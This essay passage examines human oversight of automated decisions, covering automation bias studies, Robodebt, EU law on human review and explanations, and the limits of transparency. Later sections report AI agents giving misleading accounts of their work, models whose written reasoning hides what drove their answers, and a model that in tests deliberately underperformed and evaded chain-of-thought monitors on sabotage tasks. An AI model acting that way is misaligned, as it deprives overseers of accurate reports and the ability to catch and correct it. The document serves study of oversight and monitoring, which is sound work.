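Pilots then received instructions on how to disconnect the motor, and the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 did so in March 2019. That left them a hand wheel for raising the nose, but the plane was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the wheel. They reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

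Both crews had full authority to intervene, and their lives depended on it. The Lion Air crew lacked information and time. The Ethiopian Airlines crew knew more, but they had little time and no practice with this emergency, and the means of intervening didn't work when they needed it. A reviewer therefore also needs a means of intervening that works. A housing officer can usually put a file aside until tomorrow, which makes her job easier than a pilot's, but she also has much less reason to notice that something is wrong.

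### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should prompt doubt. A reviewer may act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine didn't raise an alert. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, by rejecting good advice from a machine.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a large automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

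Warning people about the problem may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients, with suggestions from ChatGPT available. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after statistical adjustment, even though consulting the suggestions was optional. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician.

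The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work or if they already had a favourable view of AI.

These studies may overstate automation bias among professionals at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks from their own jobs. The radiologists and doctors were experts too, but no real patient depended on their answers. Some housing officers, on their thirtieth file of the day, may still behave more like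 the online workers than the experts.

People can be more prone to reject correct AI advice (algorithm aversion) than to rely too much on AI advice (automation bias). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with people at West Point, the US military academy. It found automation bias rates of 9.0% among the public and 3.9% at West Point, but algorithm aversion rates of about 45% in both groups. The study measured aversion only indirectly, so people who ignored correct advice may just have been confident in their own answers.

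An earlier medical trial illustrates how ignoring good advice can make doctors less accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors access to a language model and left others with their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

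An override depends on reviewers being able to tell good advice from bad, and a reviewer who rejects a lot of advice may be no better at this than one who accepts nearly all of it. In a European Commission study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from AI. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that they largely ignored the advice of both. Their willingness to reject the AI's advice therefore did not filter out its discrimination.

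### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose the housing system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The officers correct a share *c* of those errors and wrongly change a share *f* of the good decisions. They improve the results only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

If a system makes 4,000 decisions a month and 10% are wrong, officers who correct half of the errors and spoil 2% of the good decisions will correct 200 decisions and spoil 72. If the system improves until only 2% of its decisions are wrong, the same officers will correct 40 and spoil about 78. The officers are as skilful as before, but there are fewer errors for them to find.

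Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found much the same pattern when they pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' *g*. Combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

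The average combines two opposite results. When people alone did better than AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when AI did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified birds with 81% accuracy and AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people reached 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust themselves.

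Most of the systems in these experiments were much weaker than those of 2026. But as AI improves, systems will more often outperform the people reviewing them, and that is when human involvement lowers accuracy. A city whose system outperforms its officers is in this situation, so someone who cares only about accuracy would have a good argument against letting officers override the system freely.

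Later work gives somewhat more reason for hope. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants whether their decisions were right. The typical participant saw about 30 cases in one sitting without learning the answers. When people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), although the credible interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes no effect. When people got explanations without feedback, the pair did clearly worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). No study had varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments may explain the result.

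Even if feedback helps, many officials are unlikely to get it. A doctor may learn from a biopsy that she was wrong, but a housing officer who wrongly refuses a family a flat may never find out.

Reviewers might also do better with fewer, better-chosen cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), choosing which cases people reviewed worked better than helping people with them. Researchers sent people only the 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, and the model had got 76 of them wrong. One form of AI help then raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it had got wrong.

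Officers can also review only the decisions that families appeal. Suppose that half of the families with a wrong decision appeal, and only 5% of those with a right one. In the city where 2% of decisions are wrong, officers would then review 236 cases, of which 40 are errors. At the same rates as before, they would correct 20 errors and wrongly overturn about 4 correct decisions, so they would do some good, whereas reviewing every decision did harm. They would still miss errors affecting families who didn't know they could appeal.

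*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a different remedy with 72 doctors. Half the ChatGPT suggestions they could consult were again wrong, but one group also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each suggestion. That group scored 7.6 points higher. However, three other AI models produced the lights, so the doctors needed more AI to get better at checking ChatGPT.

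### Supervising an agent that takes many steps

Nearly all of this evidence concerns single outputs, such as one diagnosis or one loan decision. Many organisations now use AI agents, which plan a task and carry out a long series of steps themselves. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents are much harder to supervise, and that supervising them makes people worse at supervision.

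A housing officer might ask an AI agent to clear a backlog of applications. The agent reads the files, writes to landlords, updates the records and cancels lapsed offers. Its final report may look fine even if it misread a date at step 12 and cancelled an offer that was still open. By the time the officer notices, another family may have the flat. If the agent takes 200 steps and has a 1% chance of a mistake at each, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

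The officer could approve every step, but the agent works faster than she can read. After dozens of harmless requests, she is likely to stop paying attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. She could approve only the plan, but the agent may not follow it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they did, or leave out a failure.

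Mitchell and colleagues connect this with a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who called it an irony of automation that operators get the least practice on the systems they will most need to take over from. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly through deskilling and partly through boredom. The agents could then get worse too. If developers train an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write smooth summaries.

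Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on studies of older automation and on programmers' own accounts of losing concentration. No long-term study has yet followed people who supervise agents. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that agents take actions rather than return results for someone to judge, and that they are changing faster than people can get used to them. The reply is plausible, but programmers have also adapted to much automation that once looked unmanageable.

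Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, several of which would also work for ordinary case review. Besides having reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer, managers can plant known errors to see whether anyone catches them, or watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They can also rotate staff and keep the job of checking away from anyone who gains when the work is approved. The researchers admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could easily turn to other uses. It would also use up some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

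### Robodebt

The best-documented public failure of human review involved a system that used simple arithmetic and no AI agents. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes a system that took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the system treated the difference as undeclared income, and the department demanded money back unless she could show otherwise.

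Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and correctly report no income for the other half. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate A$1,000 of undeclared income for each of the 13 fortnights when she was out of work. Many people on benefits have irregular earnings, so the method was wrong for the people it was most likely to examine.

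The department had matched benefit records against tax data before, but staff used to investigate the discrepancies themselves, in about 20,000 cases a year. According to Information Age, removing staff from the process allowed the department to start that many cases in a week.

Recipients could still dispute a debt, but they had to find payslips from as far back as 2010 to do so. The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017) quotes the acting Ombudsman as saying that the scheme had shifted "complex fact finding and data entry functions" from the department to the individual. Recipients could also go to a tribunal, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous cases. Those rulings cancelled individual debts but did not change the method. The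 Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) later recommended that the government publish important rulings of this kind and bring them to senior officials' attention.

The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, could look at the whole scheme. After heavy public criticism, the department paused it in January 2017 while he investigated. In April he concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department restarted it. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his investigation.

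The income averaging stopped only after lawyers challenged the method itself. In 2019 legal aid lawyers brought a case in the Federal Court for Madeleine Masterton. The department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide, so the lawyers brought another case for Deanna Amato. That September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the department that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law. In November the department announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, and it later cancelled the old debts and repaid the money.

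The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, understood the Royal Commission's message as "there should have been a human in the loop". This is true of the first step, since an officer who rang the employer would have found out when the person had worked. But people were involved at every later stage, and some of them made the right decision. When one rule produces every decision, correcting a single case doesn't help the next person, and may remove the case that would have exposed the rule. Reviewers needed a way to get the rule suspended after finding the same error a few times.

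### What European law requires

Two European laws give people a right to human involvement. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Its Article 22 now contains the right that Danaher discussed, to avoid significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

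An organisation could try to avoid rules on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk approve everything. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder by holding that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it, even though the bank formally decides. The EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, also questions the assumption that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises the system.

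Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further into what the person must be able to do. It covers high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's eligibility for essential public benefits, so it might well apply to the imagined city. Providers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is going wrong
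- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

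Article 14 covers information, skill and authority quite well, but has much less on time or on whether a reviewer has any reason to disagree. Its provision on automation bias looks weak beside the trial in Pakistan, where doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed bad advice. Regulators could read the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system as calling for proof, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If they accept a training certificate and a working button instead, a provider could comply even if human overrides corrected few errors.

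### Can a required reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. He examined more than forty of them and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. The policies then give a false sense of security. An agency can justify buying a system it would otherwise have to reject by saying that an official will catch the mistakes. When the official misses them, she gets the blame, although the people who chose the system had far more influence over the result.

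Green would move the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that it suits the task and that any planned human oversight works. The public should have a chance to examine and reject the agency's case. In the city, the council would have to test its officers on realistic files before launch, rather than just promise that they would be there.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three American law professors, share his low opinion of how governments use human reviewers but draw a different conclusion. *Humans in the Loop* describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to make up for it, assuming the combination will have the strengths of both. But a person and a machine together have problems that neither has alone, so the three professors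 want the law to regulate the whole arrangement, including the software design, the workload and the surrounding organisation. They point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators already do this with some success.

They also point out that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. She might be there to keep things running when the system fails, to explain a decision, to take responsibility for it, to slow the process down, or to treat the applicant with dignity. Some people are only a "warm body", there because somebody felt that a human ought to be present. These other roles partly answer the accuracy argument against an override, because the meta-analysis measured how well people performed tasks and could not measure whether an applicant got a hearing. But a city that wants its officers to listen to people should say so and give them enough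 time, since four minutes for each file is too short for listening as well as for correcting errors.

Green agrees with Crootof and colleagues on much in practice. Green first asks whether a government should use the system at all, and his argument is stronger where a whole method is unlawful or plainly doesn't work, as with Robodebt. Crootof and colleagues take no side on whether to delegate a decision to a machine, and their approach is more useful for a system that is mostly good and will be used anyway.

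Institutions can fail as reviewers too. Australia's Ombudsman had the power to examine the entire scheme, much as Green would want, but officials kept the important facts from him, so his report helped put the scheme back into operation. The Royal Commission recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman investigate, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on this point.

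## What does transparency let people do, and where does it fall short?

Australia's Ombudsman cleared Robodebt after officials had kept important facts from him. Housing officers, courts and voters also depend on information, because nobody can override a decision or campaign against a rule they don't know about. Transparency has four parts: disclosing that a system is deciding, its aims and rules, its reasons, and its results. A council can disclose any of these and withhold the rest.

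### What each kind of disclosure is for

| What people learn | An applicant can | A reviewing officer can | A regulator can |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a system is deciding | ask for a person to look at her case | tell which decisions need checking | find the systems in use and inspect them |
| Its aims and rules | campaign to change them | tell whether a decision followed them | judge whether they are lawful |
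| Why it decided a case | correct a wrong fact, or appeal | notice a reason that doesn't fit the file | check whether an unlawful factor played a part |
| How its decisions have turned out | find others with the same complaint | learn which kinds of case go wrong | order changes to the whole method |

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that in the Dutch benefits scandal, an official had to review each application that a program scored as high-risk, but received no information about why the score was high. The official knew only that the system had flagged the application as suspicious, and had to guess why.

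People who see only the reasons for single decisions can also miss a pattern that shows up in the totals. Suppose the city's system gives flats to 300 of 1,000 applicants without a disability and to 150 of 1,000 applicants with one. Every refusal letter gives a true reason, such as too few points, and no letter looks odd by itself. A regulator who sees the totals can ask whether the points are unfair to disabled people. But the totals are of little use to a single applicant. If both groups should have done equally well, about 150 of the 850 refusals to disabled people were wrong, but the totals don't show which ones.

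### Burrell's three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, then at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). A company or government may keep a system secret. People may lack the expertise to understand what it publishes. Or the system may be so complex that even experts with full access can't follow how it reaches its results. One of Burrell's examples is a spam filter that assigns numerical weights to words. Anyone can read the list of weights, but it is hard to say why a harmless word like "our" should count as evidence of spam.

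Each source of opacity needs its own remedy. A law can counter secrecy by requiring publication or by letting an auditor inspect the system in confidence. People who lack expertise need education, plain summaries, and journalists or advisers who can read the technical material for them. If a system is too complex to understand, the remedy is a simpler system or better tools for analysing the current one, and sometimes a decision not to use it.

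Governments often respond to all three with publication, the remedy for secrecy. Boehmer (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Algorithmic Governance*, notes that publishing a system's code and data may let experts verify it but tells the average citizen very little. Publication would have worked well for Robodebt, because any accountant could have explained its arithmetic and its main secret was the legal advice against it. A neural network is a program that sets millions or billions of internal numbers by learning from examples, and publishing those numbers would not help most experts explain a particular refusal.

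### Four ways to get reasons from a system

The most direct way to make decisions transparent is to use a model simple enough to read. A city might score housing applicants by giving 40 points for homelessness, 20 for a disability that makes their present home unsuitable, and 1 for each month of waiting. An applicant whose disability makes her home unsuitable and who has waited 14 months gets 34 points, and she can check the sum herself.

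Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use readable models, because on well-organised data they are often about as accurate as complicated ones. In her best-known example, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts. But Zerilli, Knott and colleagues wrote in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that deep neural networks tend to outperform readable models. Both may be right about different tasks. A housing file is largely a table of facts, which suits simple rules, but a system that also has to interpret doctors' letters probably needs a language model.

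Even simple models become hard to follow as they grow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out what a model would predict for a given case, and how its prediction would change if one detail changed. The models were all types that researchers usually consider readable. The more arithmetic operations a model needed, the less accurate people's answers were. So applicants may be able to follow a points system with four criteria but not one with ninety, even if every rule is disclosed.

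Another way to provide transparency is to explain a complicated model's decision after the fact. To explain a refusal, a program can make thousands of altered copies of the applicant's file, with a slightly higher income or one child fewer. It runs each copy through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula might show that income counted most against her. The program can also look for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as four more months on the waiting list. Both methods are popular because they don't require anyone to understand the model's inner workings. But the formula only imitates the model. As Rudin points out, if an imitation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't tell whether her case is one of those.

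Researchers can also study a model's internal workings. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying, which it hadn't used. Only tracing its internal workings revealed the mismatch. Such tracing takes a lot of expert time, and the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

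The fourth way is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Since 2024, developers have trained many models to work through problems in ordinary language, producing text called a chain of thought. This text is much easier to read than the model's internal numbers, and it appears as the model works, so a monitor could stop a harmful action before it happens. It is also the method most likely to mislead people, because the text looks so much like an honest account.

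### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

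Both models are now old, but the result shows why written reasoning is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that an applicant's surname influenced a refusal. Suppose also that the system's written reasoning mentions such an influence a quarter of the time when there is one, and never when there isn't. If the reasoning mentions it, the inspector knows that the surname influenced the refusal. If it doesn't, the chance falls only from 20% to about 16%.

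Written reasoning seems more informative when tasks are long and difficult. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a monitor could detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly, and longer reasoning generally made them easier to monitor. This is consistent with the experiment with hints, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything about it but may be unable to plan a complicated task without putting some of the steps into words.

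Researchers already doubted that this would last. A mid-2025 paper, whose many co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

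OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol did, and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. It stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

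That last figure is encouraging, but it would also fall if monitors were missing more. The improvement is probably real, because OpenAI's monitors check what a model does as well as what it writes, and its other tests also found Astra better behaved. The size of the improvement is harder to tell. As models reveal less in their reasoning, outsiders have to rely more on the developer's own tests, and OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought.

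Astra uses a "looped" design, in which the model can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its work without writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would take this technique further, until people couldn't follow a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. A standard would help because a company that accepts somewhat worse performance to keep its models readable might otherwise lose customers to one that doesn't.

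### Does seeing a model's workings help people catch its errors?

Even when people can see how a model actually works, they may not use that information well. The best-known evidence comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. People recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Within each group, some saw the formula with all its numbers, while the rest saw only the predicted price. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all the ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour for those apartments came from the presentation.

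People who saw the short formula were best at working out what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw a black-box version of the eight-feature model. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

More surprisingly, people who saw the formula did less to correct a large pricing mistake than people who saw no formula. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high, which anyone who saw the formula could in principle have noticed. A second experiment with prices closer to the US average had the same result. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, neither experiment found a clear difference in how far people departed from the model's price.

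Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice, as

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

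The weight of advice is 0.5 for someone who starts at $600,000, sees a prediction of $1 million and settles on $800,000. Seeing the short formula made no meaningful difference to this measure either. In the fourth experiment, a note pointed out apartments with unusual layouts, and the harm from seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

The participants were members of the public guessing prices for a small flat fee, so the experiments don't show that a trained housing officer would be equally distracted. But they suggest that she should form a view of the family's needs before opening the system's explanation, and that the explanation should be short.

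Later work suggests that an explanation helps when it makes a decision easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On hard mazes, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers, apparently because following a marked route is much less work than finding one. The studies that Berger and colleagues re-examined suggest that feedback on people's decisions may matter too.

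An explanation can let people check a result even if it doesn't describe how the result was computed. Boehmer gives the example of residents voting on how to spend part of a city's budget. Suppose 100 voters share €100,000, and every project costs €30,000. Sixty voters support three projects in the city centre, and the other 40 support a playground in the north. If the city funds the most popular projects first, the centre gets all three of its projects and the north gets nothing. A newer procedure, the Method of Equal Shares, is provably fairer to minorities, but hardly anyone could run it by hand in a real election.

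The city can still publish an imaginary bill in which each voter starts with €1,000. The 60 centre voters each pay €500 towards one project and €500 towards another, and the 40 northern voters each pay €750 for the playground. In a few minutes, and without trusting the software, any resident can check that nobody has overspent, that supporters have fully paid for each funded project, and that supporters of the third centre project have no money left to pay for it. A resident who still thinks equal shares are the wrong idea of fairness can see exactly what she disagrees with.

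### Are human officials any more transparent?

Zerilli and colleagues think critics hold AI to a standard that human officials don't meet. People are often wrong about why they decided something, and readily invent a reason afterwards. No loan officer would cite an applicant's appearance in a letter, but a researcher they quote says a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-dressed young applicant than for an "unshaven, dishevelled bloke".

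Zerilli and colleagues also argue that explanations of algorithms should be given in terms of aims and beliefs, as the reasons of officials and judges are. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, saying so explains her choice better than a map of her brain cells would. They criticise a House of Lords committee for proposing that regulators should be able to require more transparent AI in medicine, law and finance, even if that made it less accurate. They think this would keep useful systems out of the fields that could gain most from them.

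Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out in order to reject it:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore the worry is a mistake.

The second premise looks weak even if we accept the first. If officials and machines are both opaque, a city might reasonably want more transparency from both, and the law has long made officials write down their reasons and defend them on appeal.

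There are also reasons to ask more of machines than of people. A prejudiced model affects every applicant in the city, whereas a prejudiced officer affects only the files on her own desk, and her colleagues may not share her prejudice. A model is also much easier to test. An inspector can run the same file through it a thousand times, changing only the surname, but an officer would remember the file. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend higher standards for algorithms in some situations.

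Zerilli and colleagues seem right about what applicants need. A refused family wants to know which facts counted and whether they were correct, and would gain nothing from a list of internal weights. However, a stated reason of this kind is useful only if it is true, and the studies of written reasoning give grounds for doubt. Zerilli and colleagues could answer that people's stated reasons may also be untrue. But inspectors can check a machine's stated reasons, unlike a person's, by altering the file and running the machine again.

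### What if people know and can do nothing?

If the imagined city published everything, an applicant would know exactly why the system had refused her, how it had treated everyone else and what rules it followed, but there would still be nobody who could change the decision.

*Seeing without knowing*, by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency. Ananny and Crawford think that seeing a system may not lead to understanding it, and that understanding it may not lead to control, though people who call for disclosure tend to assume both. Exposure shames only those who are vulnerable to shame, and if bad practices continue in full view, people may just become more cynical. An organisation can bury the important document under thousands of others. Published code may no longer describe the system after its developers change it. Disclosure also leaves individuals to find, interpret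 and act on the information, which takes time that many don't have.

Ananny and Crawford want people to look across the whole arrangement of software, staff and institutions, and to ask what good each disclosure will do. They are not arguing for less transparency. Robodebt supports their view up to a point. The press was already explaining income averaging in early 2017, but the department kept using it until late 2019. Still, the lawyers who eventually challenged the method in court could do so only because they knew what it was.

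Disclosure therefore works best when it triggers a response set in advance, so that action doesn't depend on a newspaper noticing the figures. For example, a city could publish how often officers overturn each rule's decisions on appeal, and commit to suspending a rule if they overturn more than one in five of the decisions appealed.

### Would people game the rules?

Another objection to transparency is that people can exploit what they know about a system. If the city gives extra points to applicants with family nearby, some may use a cousin's address to qualify. If a tax office published exactly what triggers an audit, evaders could stay just below the threshold. Companies make the same argument, though they also have an interest in protecting their trade secrets.

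How much harm gaming does depends on the rule. If applicants learn that medical evidence counts and send theirs in, the city gets better information. Gaming does harm when a rule relies on a stand-in, such as a registered address, that people can change without changing what the city cares about. Keeping such a rule secret protects it for a while, but the details tend to leak first to people with good connections or paid advisers, which is unfair in a different way. The city could instead check addresses, or audit a random sample of applications so that anyone gaming the rule risks being caught.

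The objection also applies mainly to exact rules and thresholds. It is hard to see how anyone could game a system just by knowing that it is in use or by seeing figures on how its past decisions turned out. If a threshold has to stay secret, a regulator can still inspect it in confidence.

### Lazar on what rulers owe, and Article 86

The Australian philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that people have a claim to explanations even if explanations don't improve decisions. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues roughly as follows:

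1. Organisations increasingly use secret, complex and inscrutable computer systems to govern people.
2. Governing power is permissible only if it is legitimate and the right people hold it.
3. For that, any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those who govern meet both conditions.
4. They can determine this only if those with power can explain their decisions.
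5. So those who govern owe explanations to the community.

Danaher's argument about legitimacy also requires that people can understand public decisions. Lazar differs in holding that rulers owe the explanation to the community. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises his view that the powerful must explain the decision rules and also show that the training data are appropriate evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system can make the right decisions for the right reasons. In the imagined city, a system trained on decisions made while officials were taking bribes might not meet the requirement for appropriate training data, even if each letter explained a refusal well.

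The third premise is open to challenge because a government could be legitimate without anyone being able to tell, just as a bridge can be safe before an engineer has inspected it. A defender of Lazar can reply that legitimacy differs from bridge safety because residents have to decide whether to obey, object or vote for change, and they can't base those choices on a fact that nobody can establish.

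The demand for the right reasons is a bigger practical difficulty. Researchers can't yet reliably tell why a language model made a decision, so on a strict reading a council could use a points system to allocate flats but not a language model. If the language model housed people much better, ruling it out would be a serious loss. A more lenient reading would accept extensive testing as evidence of the model's reasons, though testing can miss things nobody thought to check.

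European law gives a right to explanations mainly to individuals. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most kinds of high-risk system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Other laws can make exceptions, and the article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. The duties on most high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful that many people can rely on the article before then.

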